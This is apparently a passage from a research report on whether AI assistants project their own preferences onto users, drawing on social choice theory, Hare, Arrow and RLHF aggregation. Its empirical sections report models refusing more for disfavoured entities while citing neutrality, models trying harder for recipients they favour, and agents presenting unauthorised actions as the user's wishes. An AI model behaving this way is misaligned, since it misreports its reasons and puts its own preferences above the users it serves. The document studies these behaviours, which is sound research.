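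All these results define Pareto-inferior without counting the system's own satisfaction. If it counted like a person's, an option the system ranked strictly first could never be Pareto-inferior, since any change would make the system worse off. This holds for lotteries too, and for any number of people.

That protection disappears when the system has no unique favourite outcome. Suppose a system divides fruit between Ann and Ben and cares only about its own share. It is indifferent between splitting the fruit equally and giving each person more of the kind they prefer. The second division is better for both people and no worse for the system, so the equal split is Pareto-inferior even if the system's own preferences are counted.

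When the system does prefer one option, there are good reasons not to count that preference. It is a disposition to choose, and doesn't imply that anything goes well or badly for the system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish welfare preferences, which concern how an outcome affects one's own life, from preferences about what is best all things considered. They think Harsanyi's theorem applies most naturally to welfare preferences. The assistant's preference that visitors drink tea doesn't look like a welfare preference, because the assistant doesn't drink anything.

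Counting a benevolent system's satisfaction would also count some people's enjoyment twice. In Haller's last couple, Jake is selfish and Jane cares only about him. Jake goes to the concert and Jane stays home, and each gets a payoff of 8 in their game. But Jane's evening alone would be worth only 2 to a selfish partner, and her 8 is Jake's enjoyment counted a second time. Counting a projecting system's satisfaction is worse, because that satisfaction comes from a mistaken belief about what the people enjoy.

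Ignoring a group member's concern for others can also leave the group worse off. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) shows that a rule cannot satisfy the strong Pareto requirement if it disregards outsiders' concerns about other people's lives, treats everyone alike and follows complete agreement. If Dana minds what happens to Ben, a rule that ignores this may pick an outcome that both of them consider worse. Leaving out the assistant's preferences does not create this conflict among the people it serves, because the requirement then covers only their preferences.

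Evidence that things can go well or badly for an AI system would weaken the case for excluding its preferences. Its welfare would then be a reason to count its preferences about its own treatment, and it might sometimes be right to accept a loss for people to avoid a greater loss for the system. But there would still be no obvious reason to count its views on what Ben should drink alongside Ben's own.

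## Does self-projection give conflicting verdicts when more people are affected?

A system's verdicts conflict when it reaches different answers from different people's positions, or when its rankings form a cycle. An outcome projector never has either problem, because it attributes the ranking given by u_0 to everybody. It reaches that same ranking whether it counts votes, looks for unanimity or adds utilities. Its orders are therefore consistent, though they may be wrong for every visitor.

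Conflicts can arise in place-swapping projection, because people with identical tastes can still want incompatible things. For example, Ben and Dana may both want the last tea and disagree about who should have it. Conflicts can also arise when several systems project different tastes onto the same people, even if each system is consistent. The arithmetic below is this report's own unless a source is named.

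### The judge, the convict and the victim

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant considers the negative version of the golden rule, which forbids doing to others what one would not want done to oneself. He denies that it can be a universal law, partly because a criminal could use it to argue against the judge who punishes him. The judge would not want to go to prison, so by this rule he should not send anybody there. Kant also objects that many people would happily go without others' help if this excused them from helping. A machine that never needs help could wrongly but in good faith assume that people don't need any either.

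Kant mentions only the criminal, but the judge could also imagine being the victim, who may want the offender locked up. The golden rule then supports both prison and release, without settling whose place the judge should take. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the rule suits somebody dealing with one or two others in a small community, where shared conventions fill in the details, and that critics stretch it beyond its purpose. This is a fair defence of the rule as advice for neighbours, but it doesn't help an assistant that has to choose one drink for fifty visitors.

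### Weighing every position

The moral philosopher R. M. Hare thought that a person making a moral judgment should take up every position and weigh them all equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains his argument with a chain of debts. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. If B claims that he ought to imprison A, he commits himself to a principle under which C should imprison him. Hare thinks the argument still works if B owes nobody anything, because the principle also covers what should happen to B if he were in A's situation. In *Freedom and reason*, Hare (1963) extended this method to cases with many parties and arrived at a position close to classical utilitarianism. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), each affected person's preferences count in proportion to their strength.

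Suppose prison harms the offender by 10, and benefits the victim by 4 and each of a hundred neighbours, who will feel safer, by 0.1. The benefits total 14, so the judge should imprison the offender. If there were no neighbours, he should let the offender go. He reaches a single verdict in each case. Neil Duxbury, who applies golden rule reasoning to judicial decisions, considers Hare's account the most successful attempt to stop the rule from allowing people to impose their own preferences. He still finds a version from natural law philosophy more robust, in which doing as one would be done by necessarily means doing good to others.

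*Logic Fact and representation*, a study of Hare's theory, discusses a difficulty raised by the philosopher Ingmar Persson. A motorist wants to park where two cyclists want to leave their bicycles. His desire is stronger than either cyclist's but less than twice as strong, say 3 against 2 and 2. If he compares his desire with each cyclist's in turn, it wins both times by 3 to 2, and he parks. If he adds the cyclists' desires together, they win by 4 to 3, and he drives on. Both procedures are impartial, since neither gives his own desire extra weight, so weighing desires equally does not settle what he should do until we know whether to add them. The judge faces the same problem, because the convict's 10 is larger than the victim's 4 or any neighbour's 0.1, and comparing pairs would set the convict free.

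Hare replied that the motorist can imagine living through all three roles, one after another, in a single possible world, which would give him a reason to add the desires. *Logic Fact and representation* rejects this reply because it depends on a controversial view of personal identity and changes the case. Someone who lived through the cyclists' roles in succession would want the space on two separate occasions, whereas the actual cyclists want it at the same time. The study concludes that Hare needs a further premise to reach utilitarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar question about how Hare can prove that the logic of "ought" and "I" requires people to weigh all preferences equally.

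The designer of an AI system can build it to add up people's preferences without deriving addition from the meaning of words. But that choice needs its own defence, for instance through Harsanyi's aggregation theorem.

A projecting system also lacks a safeguard in Hare's later theory. In 1963 Hare admitted that his argument could not persuade a fanatic, such as a creditor so convinced that debtors deserve a hard time that he would accept prison if he were a debtor himself. Hare later treated the creditor's ideal as one preference among many, which the debtors' wish to stay free would usually outweigh. This works because Hare requires people who imagine themselves in someone else's place to adopt that person's preferences. A projecting system with the creditor's ideal would keep it when imagining itself in the debtors' place, so it would count each additional debtor as another supporter of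 prison.

### A cycle among three people

Suppose an assistant divides six biscuits among Ann, Ben and Dana. It always prefers to have more biscuits, cares about nothing else, and assumes that all three people feel the same. The café offers three ways to divide the biscuits.

| Option | Ann | Ben | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| z | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The assistant imagines itself in each person's position and takes a majority vote. Ben and Dana get more from y than from x, so y beats x. Ann and Dana get more from z than from y, so z beats y. Ann and Ben get more from x than from z, so x beats z, which makes the ranking circular.

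This is an instance of the Condorcet paradox. As *Paradoxes of Fair Division* explains, the Marquis de Condorcet discovered that there may be no option that a majority prefers to every other. Learning more about the visitors would not remove the cycle, because it does not come from an error about them. They may all want more biscuits, as the assistant assumes.

The assistant's choice depends on the order in which it considers the options. If it compares x with y and then compares the winner with z, it chooses z. If it starts with x and z, it chooses y, and if it starts with y and z, it chooses x. It always chooses the option it considers last, so anyone who controls the order can control the result.

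Two people cannot produce such a cycle. With only two votes, one option beats another only if at least one person prefers it and the other does not object. Every step around a cycle would therefore make somebody better off and nobody worse off. That is impossible, because the last step returns everyone to what they started with. If Ann and Ben divide a fixed number of biscuits, whatever one gains the other loses, so every vote is a tie.

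When three people divide a fixed amount that can be split finely enough, two of them can always gain by taking something from the third. Under majority rule, an equal split of two biscuits each loses to one that gives Ann and Ben three each and Dana none. That division loses to one that gives Ann none, Ben four and Dana two, which loses to another, and the cycle never ends. The uncovered set, which theorists use to narrow down the options under majority rule, doesn't help here. *The Banks Set and the Uncovered Set in Budget Allocation Problems* reports that Epstein in 1998, and Laslier and Picard in 2002, showed that this set contains every option when voters only divide up benefits.

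Changing the voting rule does not solve the problem either. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking. Suppose such a rule has to work for every possible combination of rankings and must never produce a cycle. We might also want it to

- rank one option above another whenever everybody does,
- compare two options using only people's rankings of those two, and
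- prevent any single person from always getting their way.

No rule can do all of this for two or more people. Majority voting satisfies the three conditions on the list, but it can produce a cycle. With two people, it can instead produce ties that don't fit any ranking. If Ann ranks x first, z second and y last, and Ben ranks y first, x second and z last, then y ties with both x and z, even though both people prefer x to z.

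Arrow's theorem still applies to a place-swapping projector, even though the projector attributes the same taste to everyone. People with the same taste for biscuits can have any combination of rankings, depending on how many biscuits each option gives each person. Ann will rank z first, x second and y last if the café gives her three biscuits in z, two in x and one in y, and the café can produce any ranking for anyone else in the same way. A system that uses only these rankings therefore has to give up at least one of Arrow's requirements.

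### Where does the common scale come from?

Adding utilities avoids the cycle because it takes account of how much people gain or lose. If each biscuit is worth 1, then x, y and z each have a total of 6, and the assistant can draw lots. The tie doesn't depend on that value. Each option gives one person three biscuits, another two and another one, so the total is always

u_0(3) + u_0(2) + u_0(1).

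More generally, adding gives every option a number, and a ranking by numbers can't run in a circle.

The tie depends on giving everyone the same scale. If we double Ann's numbers, x wins with a total of 9, against 8 for z and 7 for y. Doubling Ben's instead makes y win, and doubling Dana's makes z win. None of these changes alters what anybody prefers, so we cannot learn which scale is right from the choices people make for themselves.

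Place-swapping gives a common scale because the assistant evaluates every position with the same function. To compare Ann's third biscuit with Dana's first, the assistant asks which it would rather have. Harsanyi called this kind of preference, which ranks pairs of a state and a person, an extended preference, though his observer also adopts the person's tastes.

Tullberg (2012), in *The Golden Rule of Benevolence versus the Silver Rule of Reciprocity*, citing the economist Kenneth Binmore, argues that imagining oneself in another's place is useless if one turns into the other person completely. Someone who became exactly like a managing director would have fired the same employee the director did. Tullberg concludes that we have to keep some of our own standards when we change places. Keeping them lets projection produce comparisons between people, but it also makes those comparisons depend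 on who makes them.

Projection provides a common scale for comparing people's preferences, but it may not be the right one. Even fully informed observers may disagree about such comparisons, like Mongin's banker and shoemaker. The strength of a preference may not even be a single thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares someone who feels an urge to do something but doesn't do it, for no compelling reason, with someone who does it without noticing any desire. It may be impossible to say which has the stronger preference. A projecting system would still give each of them a number, but its confidence would come from using a simple method, not from knowing anything about the two people.

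The earlier convention of scaling each person's utilities from 0 to 1 has a different drawback. Suppose Ann wants coffee, Ben wants tea, and these are the only drinks on the menu. Each drink gets a total of 1, so they tie. The café then adds water, which Ben detests. On his new scale, water is 0 and tea is still 1, but coffee rises to 0.8 because he finds it much better than water. Ann still gives coffee 1 and tea 0, and she puts water at 0.5. The totals are now 1.8 for coffee, 1 for tea and 0.5 for water, so coffee wins even though neither person has changed their mind about coffee or tea. This breaks Arrow's requirement that the comparison of two options depend only on those two. The projected scale avoids this problem because u_0 does not change with the menu, but it attributes to Ann and Ben strengths of feeling that may be nothing like their own.

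### Several systems serving the same people

Suppose two place-swapping assistants both want more biscuits but differ in how much they value each additional one. The first values every biscuit equally, while the second values a share at the square root of its size, so nine biscuits are worth 3 and four are worth 2. One shop will deliver nine biscuits to Ann and none to Ben or Dana. Another will deliver four to Ann and one each to Ben and Dana. The first assistant calculates totals of 9 and 6 and chooses the first shop, while the second calculates 3 and 4 and chooses the second shop.

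Each assistant has treated the three people impartially and would make the same choice again. They agree on how many biscuits each person would get and how to add up the value. They disagree only about how quickly additional biscuits lose their value, and each has answered that question from its own preferences without asking Ann, Ben or Dana.

Outcome projectors can clash too. Imagine three of them choosing a drink for the office, with these rankings:

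| Assistant | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tea | Coffee | Water |
| B | Coffee | Water | Tea |
| C | Water | Tea | Coffee |

If the assistants vote, tea beats coffee, coffee beats water and water beats tea. No assistant could produce this cycle alone. They could add their utilities instead, but they would need a common scale to compare them, and the result would still contain no information about the visitors.

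Evidence about the visitors reduces such disagreements only if the systems let it. Suppose two partial projectors use the same evidence and the same projection weight w. When they estimate how much Ben values a drink, the evidence cancels out of the difference between their estimates, which leaves

w × (the first system's utility − the second system's utility).

If w stays fixed, this difference stays the same and each estimate stays biased, however much they learn about Ben. If both lower w as they gather evidence, their estimates converge on what the evidence supports.

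### What if everybody acted alike?

Agents with different aims might avoid clashes if each asks what would happen if all the others acted as it does. Economists call this universalisation or Kantian behaviour, although Grillo (2026), in *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, notes that it is closer to rule consequentialism than to Kant, because the agents judge a rule by its consequences. The method works well when everyone is in the same position. In 1975 the economist Jean-Jacques Laffont considered identical people who can contribute to a public good, which benefits all of them. If each person assumes that the others will give the same amount, they all choose the efficient contribution.

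When people differ, they first have to agree on what counts as acting alike. In Grillo's example, two people have incomes of 1 and 3. Each divides their income between themselves and a public good, and each person's payoff is the total given multiplied by the income they kept. If both look after only themselves, the poorer person gives nothing and the richer gives 1.5.

Suppose they universalise, and "alike" means giving the same amount. The poorer person would like both to give 0.5. The richer person would like both to give 1, which is everything the poorer one has. Each acts on their own answer, so their contributions differ. If "alike" instead means giving the same fraction of income, both independently choose half. This outcome is efficient, but the poorer person's payoff falls from 1.5 to 1. Grillo shows that two established accounts of universalisation, one by Bilodeau and Gravel and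 the other by Roemer, lead to the same contributions in this case.

Grillo proposes that people act alike when their actions together give each of them the same gain over what they would have had without cooperating. The table below shows the results of each approach. The rows for equal amounts and equal gains are this report's calculations from Grillo's example.

| Meaning of "alike" | Poorer gives | Richer gives | Poorer's payoff | Richer's payoff |
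|---|---|---|---|---|
| No universalising | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Same amount | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Same share of income | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Equal gain | about 0.19 | about 1.81 | about 1.63 | about 2.38 |

Equal gains leave both people better off than if they had not cooperated, which Grillo regards as the essence of cooperation. The other proposals he reviews do not guarantee this. Roemer asks whether anyone would want to change their contribution if everyone else changed theirs by the same proportion. The same proportional change can affect people very differently. Salonia (2025) also defines acting alike by its effects, as an equal sacrifice from the best payoff each person could get. But he calculates each person's sacrifice separately, so the results may no longer be equal when everybody acts at once. Alger and Weibull avoid asymmetry by giving every player the same chance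 of each role, like Vickrey's observer, who does not know their future place in society.

Grillo's proposal still needs a common scale because, as he acknowledges, equal gains require comparing one person's utility with another's. If we double the richer person's numbers in his example, equal gains in the new units leave the poorer person with about 1.67 instead of 1.63. He also shows that people can divide the gains in other fixed proportions without comparing their utilities. But those proportions must come from an outcome that they already accept as a reference point, so they must have settled much of the disagreement beforehand.

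The people in these models know what they want and act for themselves, whereas projecting systems act for others. Two assistants could still use universalisation to coordinate, but they would face the same question of what counts as acting alike. If it means serving the same drink, each assistant will want both to serve its own favourite, tea for one and coffee for the other. If it means taking turns, they can agree to alternate tea and coffee by day. Each assistant prefers this to always serving the other's favourite and believes it is better for the visitors too, even if everyone in the office wants water.

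## Do present language models project their preferences onto people?

Suppose the office assistant prefers tea and estimates that 70% of visitors do too. If 70% really do, the estimate is correct, however the assistant arrived at it. To show that a language model mistakenly projects its preferences onto people, an experiment has to establish that the model has a measurable preference, that its estimates or advice lean towards that preference, and that they lean further than the facts about people justify. Researchers have often measured the preference and the lean, but less often the facts about people. The study that comes closest to establishing all three is about gambles and uses models from 2024.

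### Advice to donors

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published a study in August 2026 that measures both preferences and advice. The figures here come from its February version, in which Slama and colleagues took 72 entities of a single, undisclosed kind and asked five leading models which of two had the more positive impact on the world. Each model judged every pair five times. The models also ranked 36 of the entities directly, and the two methods agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 or 0.92 for every model.

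A simulated user then said they had won $1,000 and asked which of two entities should get it. The models' advice correlated with their own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among many entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

These results show that the models have a measurable preference and that their advice leans strongly one way, but not that the models misjudged the donors. The August abstract by Slama and colleagues refers to users' priorities, but the user in the February donation prompts mentions none, so there are no stated priorities to compare the advice with. The user with $100,000 asks the model to give more to the more useful entities, which may be a request for the model's own judgement, and a model that gives its judgement is then answering the question.

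The models also refused more often when the choice involved entities they ranked low. The correlation between an entity's rank and the number of attempts needed to get an answer ranged from 0.57 to 0.83. One model cited neutrality in 92% of its refusals. A user given that explanation would not learn that the refusals depended on the model's ranking.

### When the model knows what the user wants

A system that projects its preferences onto users, unlike one that promotes its own favourite, should stop acting on those preferences once it knows what the user wants. Slama and colleagues' other tasks help distinguish the two, because the user says which entity will receive the money and asks for help in winning it. The model therefore doesn't need to infer the user's preference from its own.

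In one task, a correct answer to a true-or-false question would win the user $1,000 to donate. Two models were more accurate when the money would go to entities they preferred, one was less accurate, and two showed no significant relationship. The differences were below one percentage point. One model answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least preferred entities and 89.5% for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427.

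The researchers also gave the models 53 tasks that required tools such as web search, and 16 cybersecurity puzzles. Each model worked on behalf of its five most preferred and five least preferred entities. None did significantly better for the entities it preferred, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

*Value Leakage* found a clearer effect on effort. Its researchers told models to send money to a recipient with a payment tool that always returned an error, and counted the attempts before each model gave up. The number of attempts correlated with how much the model said it liked a donation to that recipient, at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This doesn't contradict Slama and colleagues, who measured success at tasks that models can solve. But the user had named the recipient, so the extra attempts can't come from a wrong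 guess about the user. They look more like models promoting an outcome they favour.

We would expect the weak results on the question-answering and tool-using tasks if models project only when they lack information. Slama and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Training for helpfulness may suppress the models' preferences, or the preferences may be shallow associations learned from text that produce consistent rankings but have little influence on behaviour.

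### Estimates of what other people would do

In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) looked for the false consensus effect in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 and Mixtral. They used the four stories that Ross, Greene and House had given to students in 1977. Each model played 40 student characters, half Korean and half American, with equal numbers of men and women. For each story, the researchers told the model which of two options its character had chosen and asked what percentage of the public would agree. They did this for both options, which took 320 queries per model.

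The table shows how many percentage points higher the estimate for an option was when the character had chosen it than when the character had chosen the alternative.

| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 | Mixtral | Students, 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a term paper alone or in a group | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Appear in a supermarket commercial | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
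| Pay or contest a speeding ticket | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| Vote for or against a space programme | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | about 9 |

Every model showed a statistically significant gap in three of the four stories. Choi and colleagues conclude that the effect is generally smaller in models than in people. They list a gap of 17.2 for the students in the space story, but this is the original study's average over all four stories. That average and the students' other three gaps imply a gap of about 9 in the space story, so GPT-4 and Llama 2 showed roughly twice the students' gap in that story.

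A gap between the estimates means that some were wrong, because the share of the public that favours appearing in the commercial has only one true value. At least one of Mixtral's two average estimates for that story was off by 20 points or more. But the experiment doesn't show that the models projected their own preferences, since the researchers assigned the choices. They did so because the models, when free to choose, nearly always picked the same option for a given story.

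For this report, we devised a rough test of projection using those free choices. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral contested the ticket every time, yet their estimates of how many people would pay it, averaged over the two assigned choices, were between 61% and 70%, which is the opposite of projection. In the other three stories, the average estimate favoured the model's own choice in nine of the ten cases where it favoured either option. Without knowing what the public would do, we can't say whether those nine estimates overstated how many people would choose as the model did.

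### Gambles

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models, all from 2024, to predict which of two gambles people would choose. A typical question is whether someone would rather have $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. The researchers used 9,831 such questions, each of which at least 15 people had answered, and compared the models' predictions with people's actual choices and with the rule of always taking the gamble that pays more on average.

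When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated with this rule at 0.94. When the researchers asked what it would choose itself, the correlation was 0.90. People's actual choices correlated with the rule at only 0.48, so GPT-4o predicted that people would follow the rule about as closely as it did, when they followed it much less.

The paper calls this an assumption that people are rational, but part of the mistake may be about what people want. Someone who takes a certain $5 over a gamble worth slightly more on average may simply dislike risk, which is not irrational. An assistant that made this mistake while choosing investments for Dana could expose her to losses she would have paid to avoid.

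There are several reasons to doubt that GPT-4o was projecting. The question about its own choices was meant to make it simulate a participant, so its answers may not be independent of its predictions about people. Without step-by-step reasoning, those predictions correlated with the rule at only 0.28, so the reasoning may have led the model to calculate the average payoffs and base its answer on them, whatever the question was. GPT-4o also evidently did not attribute its own choices to every decision-maker, because when Liu and colleagues asked it to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people actually choose.

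People similarly assume that others choose rationally. In a second experiment, the language models were given choices between groups of sweets and judged how strongly each choice indicated a liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's judgements correlated with people's at 0.97, and both closely matched a mathematical model of rational choice. GPT-4o could therefore have learned from human writing to expect people to choose rationally, without using any preference of its own.

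### Does information about the person help?

A model that knows nothing about Ben has to rely on a default, such as its own taste or what most people like. If it keeps relying on its own taste after learning about him, that is stronger evidence of projection. When Liu and colleagues gave the person in the gambling task a demographic profile, their results stayed the same. But such a profile may not help much in predicting someone's attitude to risk, so even a good predictor might not have changed its answers much.

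Earlier experiments used prompts to assign preferences to models. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios*, from 2024, describes models that could follow some assigned preferences but were inconsistent when told to be altruistic. The survey also covers an experiment in which adding details about a persona did not make models' strategic choices match the persona's preferences.

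*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) examines the same problem in three social dilemmas, games in which individual and collective interests conflict. It estimates both what a model seems to value and how reliably the model acts on those values. Estimates from one game generally predicted choices in another at least as well as assuming that the model would pursue its assigned priorities almost perfectly. A persona prompt is therefore an incomplete guide to what a model will do, though departures from the persona can result from careless choices as well as from the model's own preferences.

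In the same study's control condition, the models' answers to separate preference questions suggested more concern for other people and the environment than their choices in the games, where they favoured their own payoff. An experimenter looking for drift towards a model's preferences would first have to decide whether its answers or its choices in the games count as its preferences.

*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) concerns AI agents that choose for people. According to its full title, using them makes people's choices less distinctive and less diverse. One prompt asks the agent to recommend an item from a list. Others add a summary of the person, the person's previous choices, or both. Researchers can use the recommendation made without personal information as a baseline and check whether the agent's choices stay close to it when that information is added.

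Less variety doesn't by itself indicate projection. If seven out of ten visitors like coffee and the assistant can't tell which seven, it will satisfy the most visitors by ordering ten coffees. The orders then have no variety, even though the assistant has used only accurate information about people. A better test is a visitor whose unusual tastes the assistant knows. If it still orders that visitor its own favourite, and most visitors prefer something else, popularity can't explain the order.

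Sometimes the information about a person doesn't settle what to do. For example, Ben may have said that he prefers coffee to tea, but the café has only tea and water left, and he hasn't mentioned water. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that leading models systematically fail to distinguish such cases from those in which the user's stated preferences determine the choice. It warns that an agent may take an action the user never authorised and present it as what the user wanted. The model might be relying on its own preferences in these cases, but it might also tend to pick the first option or the most popular one.

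### Can an adviser's preferences be read from its advice?

In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) study what an observer can learn from an adviser's recommendations alone. They prove mathematical results and don't test any models. The adviser receives a menu S and may misread it as a different menu, I(S). It recommends whatever it ranks highest in I(S). The theory allows any misreading that satisfies monotonicity, which means that if every option in S is also in T, then every option in I(S) is also in I(T).

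Suppose the assistant recommends tea from one menu, and coffee from a larger menu that includes everything on the first. It must have noticed tea on the first menu, so by monotonicity it also noticed tea on the larger one, and it therefore ranks coffee above tea. Kops and Tsakas prove that an observer can infer only comparisons like this one, and those that follow from chaining them together, so several rankings may fit the same advice. They point out that an adviser's recommendations may therefore all agree with a person's preferences even though the adviser's own preferences differ.

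In an example constructed for this report, Ben ranks coffee first, tea second and water last. The assistant ranks water first, coffee second and tea last, but always misreads water as tea.

| Menu | What the assistant reads | Its advice | Ben's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, tea | Coffee, tea | Coffee | Coffee |
| Coffee, water | Coffee, tea | Coffee | Coffee |
| Tea, water | Tea | Tea | Tea |
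| Coffee, tea, water | Coffee, tea | Coffee | Coffee |

The advice is perfect whenever Ben has a choice. If a developer then teaches the assistant to read the word "water", it will recommend water, Ben's least favorite drink, whenever it is available. The only earlier warning would have come from a menu that listed only water, because the assistant would have recommended tea. If its advice had also been right for every single-item menu, monotonicity would have forced its ranking to match Ben's, but few people would think to test an adviser on such menus.

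Kops and Tsakas also consider a stricter condition, double monotonicity, under which I(S) is contained in I(T) only when S is contained in T. An observer who sees advice on every menu can then work out both the adviser's ranking and its misreadings. The advice may still be bad, however. For example, an adviser meets the condition if it reads coffee as tea, tea as water and water as coffee. Even if it ranks the drinks as Ben does, it recommends tea when he can have coffee or tea, and coffee when he can have only tea or water.

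Economists usually test consistency with the weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires that an adviser that recommends coffee when tea is available never recommend tea when coffee is available. If an adviser always recommends something on the menu and passes this test, it behaves as though it reads menus correctly and follows one ranking. But passing the test doesn't show whose ranking it is. An assistant that recommends tea to everybody who can have it, and coffee otherwise, passes without knowing anything about Ben. Someone has to compare its ranking with Ben's to find out whether its advice serves him.

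Consistent advice cannot reveal projection either, because the ranking behind it might be the assistant's own or its best estimate of Ben's. A researcher therefore has to measure the assistant's preferences separately. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues separate a model's preferences from its beliefs by asking for its probabilities as well as its decision. They then estimate which penalties for bad outcomes would best explain the decision. A researcher could test for projection by measuring the model's preferences this way and then separately asking it what it thinks Ben would want.

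### Other explanations for the lean

Training data can push a model's preferences and its estimates of people in the same direction, even if neither causes the other. Liu and colleagues suggest that models overestimate human rationality because editors remove mistakes from books and articles before publication. Choi and colleagues think that models learned the false consensus effect from text written by people who show it. The forum post *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that preferences are broadly similar across models, which would be consistent with a common source. Some of these preferences, such as valuing people from sub-Saharan Africa much more highly than people from Western Europe, seem unlikely to match the public's.

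An experiment could distinguish projection from a common source for a model's preference and its estimate of people by changing the preference and checking whether the estimate changes too. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models favoured equal splits when dividing money, and estimated that the models disliked inequality more than human participants did in similar experiments. They completed the first step of such a test by shifting these choices with control vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal activity. If the same adjustment also changed how equally the model expected people to divide money, this would be evidence of projection, but not conclusive evidence, because the adjustment might affect both answers directly.

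Training models to be agreeable could also produce false consensus. Choi and colleagues' prompts present an option as one the model has already chosen, and a model that tends to endorse any choice it is shown may say that most people would agree. Researchers could test this by attributing the choice to a stranger, as Krueger and Clement did with human participants. If the model's estimate of how many people would agree rises just as much, it is responding to the choice regardless of who made it. Training may also hide some of the effect. Almost all the models' estimates for the chosen option fell between 20% and 80%, and Choi and colleagues suspect that companies' efforts to make models neutral reduced the gaps.

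Prompt wording had a large effect in the same study. When the researchers added an argument against the character's choice in the supermarket story, Claude 3's gap went from 25.5 points to −29.5, and Mixtral's from 40.5 to −33.0. Both models now gave lower estimates of an option's popularity when their character had chosen it. Irrelevant text raised Llama 2's gap from 1.0 to 37.0. Asking GPT-4 to reason first reduced its gap in the space story from 20.0 to 0.3, but asking it to reason and then review its reasoning raised its gap in the supermarket story from 8.3 to 24.5. A fixed preference could hardly explain a gap that a short argument can reverse. Wording can also affect the preferences themselves, since Cook and colleagues found that hiding the social context of a game made models' choices less egalitarian. A convincing test would therefore need to measure a model's preferences and its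 estimates of people under the same range of wordings.

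## Do the same faults arise when values are learned from human feedback?

Developers usually teach a language model what people want through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's answers, and developers train it to give answers like the ones people preferred. The main difference from self-projection is that the estimate of people's preferences comes from people. But the usual method combines all the comparisons into a single score for each answer, so it treats everyone as having the same ranking, as outcome projection does. The arithmetic below is this report's own unless a source is named.

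### From comparisons to a trained model

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, describe the procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model on good examples of the task, which gives them a starting model. The starting model then writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and raters pick the answer they prefer in each pair. From these choices the developers fit a reward model, a function r that scores answers. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which

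P(a rater prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Only the gap between the two scores matters. If 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

In the third step, the developers train the language model to maximise

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model).

The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With two possible answers, the maximum is where

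odds of A after training = odds of A before training × e^(gap/β).

If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the odds of A become e^4.05, or about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives A about 98% of the time. At β = 1 it would give A 60% of the time, matching the raters' split. The fitted reward therefore reflects the raters' modest majority accurately, but optimising with a low β turns that majority into near certainty.

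Whether 98% is a good result depends on why the raters split. If everyone slightly prefers A but misjudges the answers 40% of the time, nearly everyone should get A. That doesn't follow if 60% of people want A and 40% want B, yet the fitted gap is 0.405 in both cases. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) point out in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this way of fitting comes from a tradition that treats people's choices as noisy estimates of a common truth, whereas people may disagree about an AI system's behaviour because their values differ.

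### One answer for two groups

Suppose the raters really want different things, and the users are like them. Under a single policy, users who want A get it 98% of the time, and users who want B get it 2% of the time. If the system can tell the two groups apart, it can always give each group the answer it wants. This makes both groups better off, so the single policy was Pareto-inferior.

If the system can't tell the groups apart, giving A more often helps one group and hurts the other. In that case, no fixed mixture of A and B is Pareto-inferior, though a mixture may still treat the smaller group badly.

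Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because it only measures the 0.405 more precisely. The reward model lacks information about who is asking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context, meaning anything that affects the raters' judgements but is not an input to the reward model. In the notation used for self-projection, the system sets û_i(x) = r(x) for every person i. Evidence about people in general changes r, but learning that Ben belongs to the minority changes nothing unless the designers make Ben's identity or wishes an input.

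The penalty also preserves some of the starting model's habits. If the starting model gives A only 1% of the time, training with the same reward and penalty raises this to about 37%, so the model still usually gives B although most raters prefer A. Unlimited comparisons would not change this figure, because the reward gap would stay at 0.405. If a habit of giving B counts as a preference in the thin sense, the result resembles partial projection with a weight that never falls. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, likewise describe the trained model as a midpoint between the pretrained model and one that always gives the answer with the highest win rate. A weaker penalty removes more of the old habit but also magnifies the majority's advantage.

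### What the impossibility result proves

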